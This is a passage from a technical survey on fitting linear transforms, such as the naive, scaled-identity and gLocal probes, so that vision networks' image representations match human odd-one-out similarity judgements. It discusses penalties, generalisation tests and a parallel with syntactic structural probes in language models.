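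W cannot separate two images that have the same representation. It applies the same M to every triplet, so the criterion for similarity cannot depend on the third picture, as it does for people. Because no weight can be negative, a difference between two images can never make them more similar. W also cannot extract a distinction that depends on a combination of features. For example, if a network encodes "alive" and "indoors" only as two separate directions, no linear map can group living things indoors with lifeless things outdoors and set both apart from the rest.

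The fit has many adjustable values. For a representation with 768 units, W has 589,824 entries. M is symmetric, so only 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 of its entries are distinct. With 4,096 units, W has 16.8 million entries and M has 8.4 million distinct ones. For comparison, Muttenthaler's group had about 433,000 triplets for each fit in 2022.

Those triplets covered two thirds of the objects, or 1,236 photographs, whose vectors span at most 1,236 dimensions. A representation with 4,096 units therefore has at least 2,860 dimensions that do not affect the training loss. How W transforms these dimensions depends on its starting values and the penalty, but a new photograph may well differ from the others along them.

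### What the bias can change

With b included, the similarity has three more terms:

S(i, j) = xᵢᵀMxⱼ + hᵢ + hⱼ + bᵀb, where hᵢ = bᵀWxᵢ.

Each object gains a score h, which is one number computed from its representation. The term bᵀb is the same for all three pairs in a triplet, so it cancels in the softmax. The sum hᵢ + hⱼ equals the total of all three scores minus hₖ, and the total cancels too. This leaves

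p(k is odd) ∝ exp(xᵢᵀMxⱼ − hₖ).

The bias thus lets some objects be the odd one out more often than others, regardless of which objects they appear with. Lowering an object's score by 0.69 doubles its odds of being the odd one out relative to either of the other two. In the example, b = (0, −1) gives the toaster a score of 2 and the two animals −2 each. This makes living things more likely to be the odd one out, and the probability that the toaster is the odd one out falls from 0.999 to 0.95.

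The bias also makes the fit independent of the representation's origin. Adding a constant vector a to every representation gives W(x + a) + b = Wx + (Wa + b), so changing the bias can cancel the shift. The penalty applies only to W, so the best value of the objective stays the same. Without b, the result depends on whether the researcher centred the representation first.

The effect of b depends on the similarity measure. If the softmax used straight-line distances, b would have no effect, because (Wxᵢ + b) − (Wxⱼ + b) = W(xᵢ − xⱼ). With cosines, which Linhardt and colleagues use in their objective, b moves the point from which the angles are measured. That can change which item is the odd one out, as the shift along the background axis did in the zero-shot example.

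The bias seems to matter little for accuracy. With W alone, Muttenthaler and colleagues reported 59.9% for CLIP RN50 and 60.6% for CLIP ViT-L/14. With W and b, the 2023 paper reported 59.9% and 60.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because the two papers also used different optimisers.

### One weight per feature

A full matrix is the most flexible linear map, and the first study of this kind with deep networks used a much simpler one. Peterson and colleagues gave each feature (each unit's activation) a single weight and modelled the similarity of two images as

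s(i, j) = Σ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ,

where fᵢₖ is the activation of unit k for image i. They call the diagonal matrix of these weights W, but it plays the part of M above. If the weights are not negative, their square roots are the factors by which the map stretches each unit's activations. Peterson's group allowed negative weights, since they needed only the similarities and not the transformed vectors.

Their human data were ratings, so they didn't need a softmax. The predicted rating is a weighted sum of the products fᵢₖfⱼₖ, so finding the weights is an ordinary regression with one row for each pair of images and one column for each unit. They used ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights. They chose the strength of the penalty by six-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into six parts and tests on each part after fitting on the other five.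 Each set of 120 images has 7,140 pairs, which is few for fitting the 4,096 weights needed for VGG, the best of the four classifiers, and far too few for fitting a full matrix.

The table gives the share of variance in human ratings that VGG explained. In the "new pairs" column, the test pairs were new, but their images could also appear in training pairs. In the "new images" column, no image appeared in both training and test pairs.

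| Image set | Raw | Fitted, new images | Fitted, new pairs | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The often-repeated result that the fit nearly doubles the explained variance comes from testing on new pairs of images that were already used in the fit. Averaged over the six sets, the score is 0.37 before the fit, 0.68 on new pairs and 0.49 on new images. About three fifths of the apparent gain therefore depends on having seen the same images during the fit. The rest is a real improvement and appears in every set. When Peterson's group shuffled the features, the explained variance never reached 0.01, so flexible regression alone doesn't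 produce this improvement.

Weights fitted to one set always did worse on another set than the raw representation did. Weights fitted to animals, for instance, explained 0.02 of the variance for furniture, against 0.19 for the raw representation. Fitting all six sets together worked better, raising the explained variance from 30% to 60%. Peterson's group also reports 0.53 to 0.63 for weights trained on five sets and tested on the sixth. The value for fruits, 0.63, is higher than both the 0.53 from weights fitted to fruits and the 0.57 agreement among raters, so it is hard to accept as a score on an unseen set.

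A second experiment tested the weights on a different kind of behaviour. Peterson's group took 120 new images from each domain, sorted them by computer into two to four groups according to raw or fitted similarities, and asked a total of 2,880 people to learn the groups by trial and error. Groups based on fitted similarities were easier to learn than those based on raw similarities when the features came from the networks, but harder when they were older, hand-designed image features. This suggests that the weights carry over to new images only when the features already hold the relevant information.

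### Why single units may be the wrong axes

Weighting units one by one makes sense if each unit represents something that people might attend to. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, doubt that units do this. They conclude that the axes are completely arbitrary because a classifier's last layer can compensate for any rotation. That is slightly too strong for layers whose units cut off negative values, but nothing in a classifier's training assigns one psychological property to one unit, and the diagonal map works best when units and properties match in this way.

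To fix this, they changed the axes before fitting. They ran 23,400 other bird photographs through the network VGG16 and found the principal components of the activations, which are the directions of greatest variance, ordered from most to least. Keeping only the first k components bases the axes on the data and limits the number of values to fit.

The human data covered 208 bird photographs, 13 for each of 16 species. Participants saw a query image and chose either the more similar of two reference images or the two most similar of eight. Choosing two from eight implies twelve comparisons, since each chosen image is judged more similar to the query than each of the six others. The data contained 112,784 comparisons, and guessing would get half of them right. The model computes the similarity of the query to each reference and passes the difference through a logistic function, which is the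 softmax for two options.

Attarian and colleagues compared four kinds of matrix between the query and the reference: the identity, a non-negative diagonal matrix, a symmetric matrix of the form VᵀV (the M of the affine probe), and an unconstrained matrix. Accuracy rose in that order. The raw representation predicted 67.8% of the choices, a version of Peterson's method 78.0%, and the unconstrained matrix 90.3%. Cutting the 4,096 dimensions to 2,048 did not reduce accuracy.

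The unconstrained matrix can make image A more similar to B than B is to A. Psychologists have long reported such asymmetries. For example, people may find North Korea more like China than China is like North Korea. The bird task allows for asymmetry because the query has a special role. In the odd-one-out task all three images have the same role, so a symmetric M is enough for the THINGS probe.

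The 90.3% accuracy was measured on new comparisons between images already used in the fit. Accuracy fell when the images were new too, although the four matrices ranked in the same order. The twelve comparisons from each trial are also closely related, so the test was easier than it looks if a trial's comparisons were split between the training and test sets. Attarian's group had expected severe overfitting, because the largest matrix had about 185 entries for every training comparison, but saw only a little. The drop on new images suggests that some of the overfitting was to the images themselves, which a test on new comparisons between the same images can't reveal.

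### Maps between one weight per unit and a full matrix

A map can also have fewer outputs than inputs. Avitan and Golan tested a thin matrix that turns the p activations into ten numbers, so M has at most ten directions with a weight above zero. Each of those directions can mix all the units, which a diagonal map can't do. The table compares the number of fitted weights, leaving out any bias.

| Map | 768 units | 4,096 units |
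|---|---|---|
| one weight per unit | 768 | 4,096 |
| thin matrix with 10 outputs | 7,680 | 40,960 |
| regression onto 45 VICE dimensions | 34,560 | 184,320 |
| full matrix W | 589,824 | 16,777,216 |

Avitan and Golan scored 20 vision networks on the THINGS triplets, first with no fit, then with a diagonal matrix, the thin matrix and a full matrix. They always tested on images left out of the fit. Accuracy increased at each step. The full matrix therefore uses information that ten directions can't hold, but its extra flexibility also makes the networks harder to tell apart.

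### Regression onto the VICE dimensions

The third map in the table takes a different route to the same goal. Instead of fitting a matrix to choices, Muttenthaler and colleagues predict the VICE dimensions directly. For dimension d they look for a row of weights A_d and a constant b_d that minimise

Σ (Y_id − A_d xᵢ − b_d)² + α_d‖A_d‖²,

where Y_id is the value of object i on dimension d. This is ridge regression again, done 45 times. The 45 predictions for an image form a new vector, and inner products of these vectors give an odd one out for each triplet.

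The targets are fixed, labelled dimensions, so each row of A has a meaning, unlike the rows of W. The quality of the fit can show, for example, that a network represents food well and sports equipment badly. Linhardt and colleagues compare the layers of Stable Diffusion this way. But VICE is itself a model of the choices, so the regression can't recover anything that VICE misses.

Across the networks that Muttenthaler's group tested, odd-one-out accuracy after regression correlated with accuracy after probing at r = 0.982. The two methods rank networks almost identically, so the ranking is unlikely to depend on details of the softmax fit. The two maps may still differ, since different maps could produce the same ranking. The regression also scored slightly higher. Muttenthaler's group suspects this is because VICE learned its values from triplets that included every object, which gave the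 regression, but not the probe, indirect access to human choices about the test images.

### Training settings

The table lists the main choices in four papers. The 2022 and 2023 papers are by Muttenthaler's group, the 2024 paper by Linhardt's group, and the 2025 paper by Avitan and Golan.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted values | W | W and b | W and b | W |
| Similarity in the softmax | inner product | inner product | cosine | inner product |
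| Penalty pulls W towards | zero | zero, or a multiple of the identity | zero | a multiple of the identity |
| Values of λ tried | 0.0001 to 1 | 0.01 to 10 (identity version) | 0.0001 to 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁵ |

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues initialized W with small random numbers centred on zero. If W started at exactly zero, a tiny change to it would have no first-order effect on the similarities, so gradient descent would have no direction to follow. They used Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.001. They trained for at most 100 passes through the data, stopping early if performance on held-out data had barely changed for ten passes. They chose λ separately for each network by cross-validation, dividing the objects into three parts.

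The 2023 fits used plain gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. A step size of 0.001 again generally worked best. All the probing experiments in that paper, including the search for good settings, took about 400 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

Avitan and Golan fitted the model with L-BFGS, a method that uses both the slope of the loss and an estimate of how that slope changes. They processed all the triplets at every step. They divided the similarities by a temperature T, held constant during the fit. Dividing every similarity by T has the same effect on the predictions as dividing W by √T, so T matters only in combination with the penalty. After the fit, they adjusted T until the model's simulated answers were as variable as people's. In their simulations, they started W at the identity matrix so the search would begin from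 the raw representation.

These differences probably matter less than they seem to. With inner products and the Frobenius penalty, the objective is a convex function of M, so it has no local minima above the lowest value where a search could get stuck. Any sound optimiser that runs long enough should reach that value. The starting point matters more when training stops early, or for directions that the training photographs don't cover.

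## Penalties on the matrix and how close the result stays to the original

Published versions of the probe add a penalty on W, because a matrix with hundreds of thousands of entries could otherwise rearrange a representation almost arbitrarily. Linhardt and colleagues use the Frobenius penalty to keep the transformation small, "in order not to distort the original representations too much". If a small change is enough to bring a representation into line with people, the network's own geometry was already nearly right. The more drastic the change needed, the more of the agreement comes from the human data used in the fit.

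### Small is not the same as close

The probe fitted to the dog, the cat and the toaster had W = diag(0.2, 2), so its squared norm is 0.2² + 2² = 4.04. The table compares it with three other matrices. The bias is zero throughout.

| Matrix | Squared norm | Cosine of dog and cat | Probability that the toaster is the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity (no change) | 2 | −0.800 | 0.0000001 |
| twice the identity | 8 | −0.800 | practically 0 |
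| W | 4.04 | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| W divided by ten | 0.04 | 0.835 | 0.35 |

Twice the identity matrix has the largest penalty but changes no cosine. Dividing W by ten cuts the penalty to a hundredth of its value but leaves the cosines just as distorted. Only the confidence changes, with the probability of the toaster falling to 0.35, barely above chance.

The effect of the penalty depends on which similarity goes into the softmax. With inner products, confident predictions need a large W, so the penalty limits confidence. That is useful because people often disagree, but a single temperature can do the same without changing the geometry. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues tuned a temperature for the raw similarities to match a model's confidence to its accuracy as closely as possible.

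When similarity is measured with cosines, the penalty doesn't even limit confidence, because shrinking W and b together lowers the penalty without worsening the fit. The objective then has no minimum, and the penalty alone does not bound the distortion. Any limit has to come from the optimization, for instance from its starting point or early stopping.

Linhardt and colleagues use cosines in their formula but call their map the naive transform, which Muttenthaler's group fitted with inner products in 2023. If their code follows the formula, the penalty can't serve its stated purpose. If it follows the 2023 version, the penalty limits confidence but doesn't favour a W that keeps the result close to the original representation.

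### Which directions the Frobenius penalty removes

The squared norm of W equals the sum of the weights that M = WᵀW gives to its perpendicular directions. Each unit of weight adds λ to the penalty, whatever its direction, so the fit gives weight only to directions that improve the predictions enough to offset this, and gives the rest zero.

We can work this out for the example if the fit may only stretch the two axes. Any weight on the background makes the human choice less likely, so the best weight there is zero. Let m be the weight on animacy, which is the square of its stretch. The inner products are then m for the dog and the cat and −m for the other two pairs, and the objective becomes

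log(1 + 2e^(−2m)) + λm.

When the penalized loss is at its minimum, the probability of the toaster is 1 − λ/2, which is 0.995 for λ = 0.01, 0.95 for λ = 0.1 and 0.5 for λ = 1. At all three strengths, the dog and the cat have a cosine of 1 because they differed only in their backgrounds. Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 therefore makes the probe less confident but does not restore the difference between the two animals. When λ is 4/3 or more, the best W is the zero matrix and all three similarities are equal.

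Avitan and Golan report that a strong Frobenius penalty can reduce accuracy below the zero-shot level. They attribute this to W shrinking towards zero, which pulls the predictions towards equal probabilities for all three images. But shrinking alone wouldn't lower accuracy, because dividing every similarity by the same number leaves the odd one out unchanged. More likely, the probe loses directions as λ grows, including some that contributed to zero-shot accuracy.

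### Pulling W towards the identity

The scaled-identity penalty measures the distance from W to the nearest multiple of the identity matrix. Call that multiple c. Multiplying out the square gives

‖W − cI‖² = ‖W‖² − 2c tr(W) + pc²,

where p is the number of units and tr(W), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of W. The expression is smallest when c = tr(W)/p, the average diagonal entry. Substituting this value leaves

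‖W‖² − tr(W)²/p.

In the example, the trace is 2.2 and p is 2, so c = 1.1 and the penalty is 4.04 − 4.84/2 = 1.62. Summing the squared distances from c gives the same result, since each stretch is 0.9 away from 1.1 and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. Twice the identity now has a penalty of zero.

The two penalties differ most in directions that have no effect on the training triplets. Suppose the representation has a third axis for pose, and all three photographs are at zero on it, so the stretch along this axis doesn't affect the predictions. The Frobenius penalty sets that stretch to zero, so two photographs that differ only in pose end up at the same point. The scaled-identity penalty sets it to 1.1, the average of the other two stretches, which preserves the difference in pose.

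The next table gives the best stretches for the two-axis example under each penalty, again with a diagonal W and no bias.

| Penalty | λ | Background stretch | Animacy stretch | Probability of the toaster | Cosine of dog and cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | 0.01 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| Frobenius | 0.1 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Frobenius | 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| scaled identity | 0.01 | 0.27 | 1.97 | 0.998 | 0.70 |
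| scaled identity | 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.61 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| scaled identity | 1 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Both penalties allow a large change from the raw cosine of −0.80, because no small change would get this triplet right. The scaled-identity penalty still leaves the background some weight, and strengthening this penalty moves the cosine back towards −0.80.

This penalty also falls when the whole matrix shrinks. It is only 0.016 for W/10, which distorts the cosines as much as W does. The penalty therefore preserves the geometry only if something else keeps W from shrinking, as the inner-product softmax does. If the fit used cosines, W and b could again shrink together without making it worse. Dividing the penalty by ‖W‖² would stop shrinking from lowering it, because the ratio is 0.40 for both W and W/10.

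The penalty also applies to rotations, even though they change no similarity. A quarter turn of the plane, for example, has a trace of zero and a penalty of 2. This does not harm the fit, because the human choices determine W only up to a rotation. The penalty favors the rotated version of W closest to a multiple of the identity, whereas the Frobenius penalty is the same for all of them.

As λ grows, W approaches a multiple of the identity, and the human choices determine only the size of that multiple. Avitan and Golan fit no bias, so in their version too strong a penalty just returns the predictions to the zero-shot ones. If a bias is fitted, the origin can still move, because neither penalty restrains the bias.

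With each penalty at its best strength, they found no meaningful difference in accuracy between the two penalties across their 20 networks, whether the matrix was diagonal, thin or full. Their equivalence test allowed a gap of up to five percentage points, which is generous when networks in this field often differ by one or two, but the two sets of scores also overlapped. Accuracy in predicting people's choices therefore gives little reason to prefer either penalty, and the case for the scaled identity depends on how the penalties affect the rest of the representation.

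Even with this penalty, the fit can change the geometry substantially. Avitan and Golan compared the squared distances between all pairs of THINGS images before and after the fit, and measured the shift as one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. The shift was 0.17 for CLIP RN50 and 0.54 for DINOv2, a self-supervised network. The estimated number of dimensions that account for meaningful variance fell from 47 to 16 in CLIP RN50 and from 476 to 74 in DINOv2. The same form of penalty can therefore allow much larger changes in one network than in another.

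### The gLocal transform, term by term

Muttenthaler and colleagues saw a trade-off in early experiments with the scaled-identity penalty. Maximising agreement with people slightly hurt performance on other tasks, while a large λ gave back nearly the original representation. They therefore added a loss that protects each image's neighbours. The gLocal transform minimises

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ(‖W‖² − tr(W)²/p).

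L_global is the negative log-likelihood of the human choices, computed from inner products as before. The last term is the scaled-identity penalty. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances matching the human choices against preserving neighbours. At α = 0 only the human choices and the penalty remain, which gives the scaled-identity fit, and at α = 1 the human choices drop out.

L_local needs no human judgements. It uses photographs from ImageNet and compares each photograph's neighbours before and after the transformation, in three steps:

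1. Compute the cosines between one photograph and all the others in the original representation, divide them by a temperature τ, and apply a softmax. The result is a set of probabilities q, with the highest values for the closest photographs.
2. Do the same with the transformed representation to get probabilities r.
3. Compute the cross-entropy −Σ q log r, which is lowest when r equals q, and average over the photographs.

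With a small τ, nearly all of q is concentrated on the closest photographs. Pushing a close neighbour away then increases the loss sharply, while rearranging distant photographs barely changes it as long as they stay distant. The loss can therefore preserve how the dog photographs are arranged relative to one another while still allowing them all to move away from the kitchen photographs.

For the dog in the example, with the cat and the toaster as the only other photographs and τ = 0.5, q is 0.96 for the toaster and 0.04 for the cat. After W is applied, r is 0.03 for the toaster and 0.97 for the cat, and the cross-entropy rises from 0.17 to 3.24. If W is replaced by twice the identity, the cross-entropy stays at 0.17. Because this loss uses cosines, shrinking W and b together can't reduce it, so it measures distortion more directly than either penalty on the matrix.

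With three photographs, the local loss directly conflicts with the human choice, because the dog's nearest neighbour is the toaster. The two conflict less in a large collection, where a dog's nearest neighbours are mostly other dogs, whereas the THINGS triplets compare randomly chosen objects. ImageNet photographs also vary along directions that the THINGS photographs don't cover, so the local loss constrains parts of W that the triplets leave undetermined.

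Once fitted, the transform is only a matrix and a bias, so applying it takes little compute. ViCCo Group's *Aligning neural network representations with human similarity judgments*, a guide to a software library for extracting activations, provides ready-made gLocal transforms for a few models, including CLIP and DINOv2.

### Neighbours kept and performance on other tasks

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how much of the original structure each transform keeps. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, they found the nearest neighbour in the original CLIP ViT-L representation and checked whether it was still the nearest after the transform. They also ran two kinds of task that involve no human similarity judgements. Five-shot classification trains a linear classifier on five labelled photographs per class. Anomaly detection ranks photographs by how far they lie from examples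 of one normal class; guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The table gives results for CLIP ViT-L/14, and the last two rows are averages over several datasets.

| | Raw | Naive | Scaled identity | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours kept | 100% | 12.2% | 73.7% | 76.3% |
| Odd-one-out accuracy | 46.71% | 60.13% | not reported | 60.05% |
| Five-shot accuracy | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.92% | 69.91% |
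| Anomaly detection | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.49 | 95.19 |

The naive transform gains 13.42 points of odd-one-out accuracy but loses 20 points of five-shot accuracy. The five-shot classifier is linear, so given enough examples it could undo any invertible W. Either the transform has reduced some useful directions to almost nothing, or five examples per class are too few to restore them. The first explanation fits how the Frobenius penalty works. Muttenthaler's group also looked at neighbouring photographs and found that the naive transform seems to discard everything non-semantic, while the raw and gLocal representations remain sensitive to pose, colour and the number of objects.

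The gLocal transform also stays closer than the naive one to the original distances in two example pairs of objects. The cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between curry and scrambled egg is 0.303 in the raw representation. The naive transform shrinks it to 0.005, which makes the two dishes almost indistinguishable, while the gLocal transform raises it to 0.401. A cat and a traffic light start at a similar distance, 0.285, which the naive transform increases to 1.379 and the gLocal transform to 0.982. Both transforms place the two foods much closer together than the cat and the traffic light.

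The gLocal transform achieves 13.34 of the naive transform's 13.42 points, and the pattern is similar for CLIP RN50 and for a ViT-L/14 trained on a different collection of captioned images. Most of the naive transform's damage is therefore unnecessary for predicting people's choices. It affects fine distinctions that triplets of random objects rarely test. Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared the representations on CLIP's ten largest principal components and, separately, on the remaining 758. The gLocal representation was closer to the naive one than to the raw one in the top ten, but closer to the raw one in the rest. The change that aligns CLIP with people thus mostly rearranges its broadest distinctions.

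This strengthens the case that CLIP already encoded those distinctions, since a map that has to preserve the fine structure is less free to create a new space that fits the human data. The change is still substantial. About a quarter of the photographs had a different nearest neighbour even under the gLocal transform, and the cat and the traffic light ended up more than three times as far apart as before.

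A control experiment suggests that the improvement on other tasks comes from the human choices and not from the penalised linear map alone. Muttenthaler's group replaced each participant's choice with one of the other two images at random and refitted the gLocal transform. For all the CLIP models, the resulting representations did slightly worse on the other tasks than the raw ones, and much worse than those produced by the transform fitted to the real choices.

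Google DeepMind (2025) describes a more severe version of the naive transform's problem. Fine-tuning a powerful vision model's weights directly on the THINGS judgements makes it overfit to the small set of images and forget many of its earlier skills. The researchers instead froze the model and trained a small adapter on top of it. Freezing protects the network itself, but an adapter can still distort the network's representation, as the naive transform does even though it also leaves the network frozen. The adapter therefore still needs a suitable penalty.

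### Where the gLocal transform did not help

The improvement on other tasks was inconsistent for networks trained on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four of these networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) on six five-shot datasets. All four improved on the dataset with the 13 broadest categories, ResNet-50 by almost ten points. On a version with 30 categories, two improved and two got worse. On the other four datasets every network got worse, in some cases by more than seven points. Anomaly detection also got worse in most tests.

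Muttenthaler's group conjectures that the gLocal transform can succeed only if a representation already captures the concepts people use to organise objects, and that ImageNet representations may not. This would explain the contrast with CLIP, but CLIP also learned from far more images and with a different objective, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Two CLIP models trained on a public collection of captioned images did not improve everywhere, losing up to about a point on the most fine-grained datasets, where a better arrangement of broad categories helps least.

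### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Researchers choose λ by cross-validation, keeping the value whose probe agrees best with people on objects left out of the fit. In the 2022 experiments by Muttenthaler and colleagues, the best value varied between networks.

One reason to expect this is that the same λ restrains W more in some networks than in others. If one network's activations are ten times as large as another's, a W one tenth the size gives the same predictions. Its squared norm is a hundred times smaller, so λ = 0.1 restrains it only as much as λ = 0.001 restrains the other network's W. This applies to both penalties, so using a single λ for all networks would arbitrarily favour some of them.

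The gLocal transform has more settings to choose. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues tried all 320 combinations of four learning rates, four values of λ, five of α and four of τ. For both CLIP RN50 and CLIP ViT-L/14, agreement with people was highest at α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, and τ hardly mattered. Neither value lies at the edge of its range, so the researchers consider it plausible that both the local loss and the penalty are necessary.

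The results on other tasks support the local loss less strongly. The gLocal transform had a higher five-shot average than the scaled-identity fit for six of eight networks, but never by much more than two points. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the two averages were nearly identical. Most of the improvement over the naive transform comes from pulling W towards the identity instead of towards zero.

Choosing the best of many settings also inflates the winning score if the same objects are used to choose the settings and report the accuracy. Muttenthaler's group selected its gLocal settings by accuracy on a held-out test set, so the reported gLocal score may be slightly too high. The effect should be small with many thousands of triplets in the test set, but the 0.08-point difference from the naive transform is also small. In their simulations, Avitan and Golan avoided the problem by setting aside a third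 of the images for the final test, then using four fifths of the rest for fitting and one fifth for choosing λ.

Cross-validation on triplets selects for agreement with people without measuring distortion. The naive and gLocal transforms differ by less than a tenth of a point on that criterion, but the naive transform keeps 12% of nearest neighbours and gLocal keeps 76%. When several settings agree with people about equally well, a researcher who wants to stay close to the original can choose the one that keeps the most neighbours.

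## Testing whether the fitted map generalises

The accuracy of a fitted map is hard to interpret without knowing which data the researcher held out of the fit. Holding out a random share of the triplets, as is usual in machine learning, would leave almost nothing new to test with THINGS. In the first release of 1.46 million triplets, each of the 1,854 objects appears about 2,360 times. If a random third of the triplets went into the test set, every object in them would also appear in about 1,575 of the triplets used for fitting.

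A probe can exploit this without using any information from the pictures. Suppose we replace the network with a generator that gives each photograph 4,096 random numbers. The 1,854 vectors are almost certainly linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), so we can find a W that maps each one to any target we like, including that object's VICE vector padded with zeros. This probe could therefore come close to VICE's score of 63.8% on new triplets of old objects, but on new objects it would drop to 33.3%. A strong penalty on W would make memorising harder, but cross-validation on random triplets would favour a weak penalty, because memorising improves accuracy on those triplets.

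### Splitting by object

Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore split the objects instead of the triplets. They randomly assign two thirds of the objects to fitting and the rest to testing, and keep a triplet only if all three of its objects are in the same set. A triplet has a (2/3)³ = 8/27 chance of being entirely in the fitting set and a (1/3)³ = 1/27 chance of being entirely in the test set, so they discard the remaining two thirds of triplets, which mix the sets. Of the 1.46 million triplets, about 433,000 remain for fitting and 54,000 for testing.

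The group tried dividing the objects into two, three, four and five parts, holding out one part for testing each time. The table shows the drawbacks of each choice. The last column is the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 60%, calculated as if the test triplets were independent.

| Parts | Objects for fitting | Triplets for fitting | Triplets for testing | Discarded | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
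| 2 | 927 | 183,000 | 183,000 | 75% | ±0.2 |
| 3 | 1,236 | 433,000 | 54,000 | 67% | ±0.4 |
| 4 | 1,390 | 616,000 | 23,000 | 56% | ±0.6 |
| 5 | 1,483 | 748,000 | 12,000 | 48% | ±0.9 |

Splitting the objects into three or four parts gave the best probed scores, and the group chose three because it leaves a larger test set. The true margins of error are wider than those in the table because the 54,000 test triplets contain only 618 objects. Each object appears in about 260 triplets, so one unlucky draw of objects affects many triplets at once. Repeating the whole procedure with different draws would show how much the score varies.

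The same kind of split works on a much smaller scale. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt a similarity model to single people, each of whom arranged 100 photographs. They fit one weight per feature on 80 photographs and test on the other 20. Of the 4,950 pairs, they use 3,160 for fitting and 190 for testing, and discard the 1,600 that have one photograph in each set. They repeat the five-part division ten times with new random assignments and average the results, which is sensible with so few test pairs.

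An object-level split still leaves similar objects in both the fitting and test sets. If the cheetah is in the fitting set and the leopard is in the test set, the probe can succeed by treating the leopard as a cheetah. Its success is evidence that the representation places the two cats near each other, but weaker evidence that one direction separates animals in general from everything else. A stricter test would leave a whole category, such as all mammals, out of the fit.

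### Other people, other pictures, other tasks

All the THINGS triplets come from one task and one set of photographs. To test whether the map had adapted to that task and those photographs, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted it to THINGS alone and then applied it, unchanged, to the pictures from three other studies. The table gives the rank correlation between CLIP ViT-L/14's similarities and people's.

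| Human data | Task | Raw | Naive transform | gLocal transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | arranging pictures from 48 object categories | 0.355 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
| Cichy and colleagues | arranging 118 natural images | 0.363 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Peterson and colleagues | rating pairs from 0 to 10 | 0.260 | 0.688 | 0.688 |

These are large improvements. On Cichy's images, the squared correlation rises from 0.13 to 0.54. The map was fitted without the new participants' answers, so it can't have memorised them, and its success can't come from a peculiarity of the 1,854 photographs or the odd-one-out task. The gLocal transform transfers as well as the naive one, to within 0.001, so the part of the naive transform that scrambles each image's neighbours doesn't account for the improvement on other data.

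However, all three studies use pictures of everyday things, as THINGS does. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that choices among randomly drawn objects mostly reflect broad categories. In CLIP, the fitted maps generally pull members of the same broad category together and push different categories apart, although food and drink move closer to each other. A map that did only this would raise the score on any mixed collection of animals, food and tools. It might not improve the score for judgements among fruits, or for pictures unlike any of these, such as X-rays and abstract patterns. The single correlation for Peterson's data doesn't show how the map did on each of his six categories separately, so it doesn't settle the matter.

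We also can't tell from transfer how much of the agreement the network's training produced. If animals tend to stand on grass and kitchen tools on worktops, a probe that had learned to read the background would do well on new animals, in new photographs and with new participants. Part of the rise in agreement may even come from corrections that need no human labels, such as centring or whitening. Separating the network's contribution from these effects requires comparing its representations with ones that lack what it learned.

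### A precedent from the study of grammar

Researchers who study language models met the same problem with a very similar probe. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post that explains the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "store" and "was" are adjacent, but it is the chef who was out of food. Linguists draw such relations as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In this sentence's tree, "chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four links away.

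Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a linear map B could turn a model's word vectors into points whose distances match the number of links. The squared distance between words i and j after the map is

(hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀBᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ),

where hᵢ is the model's vector for word i. BᵀB does the same job as M = WᵀW in the affine probe. Hewitt and Manning fitted B to sentences with known trees. For new sentences, they joined the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counted the links that matched the true tree.

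They ran the probe on two trained models, BERT and ELMo, and on representations that should help with grammar but could not contain a syntax tree.

| Representation | Correct links |
|---|---|
| each word linked to the next, without a network | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors before they take in any context | 26.8% |
| average of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% |
| those vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% |
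| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

ELMo's trained layer beats the context-free vectors by 50 points, but a layer of the same size with random weights beats them by 33. The random layer still mixes information from neighbouring words, which are often linked. Training accounts for the remaining 17 points, which is still strong evidence that ELMo had learned something about sentence structure. Hewitt and Manning also varied the number of outputs of B and found no improvement beyond 64 or 128. The vectors had up to 1,024 entries, so the probe was using a small part of the space.

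Even good baselines don't rule out every alternative explanation. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether syntactic probes find abstract grammar or rely on simpler cues, and how the distance between words, their depth in the syntax tree and their predictability affect the probes. In images, the background of a photograph is a similar cue.

### Untrained networks and raw pixels

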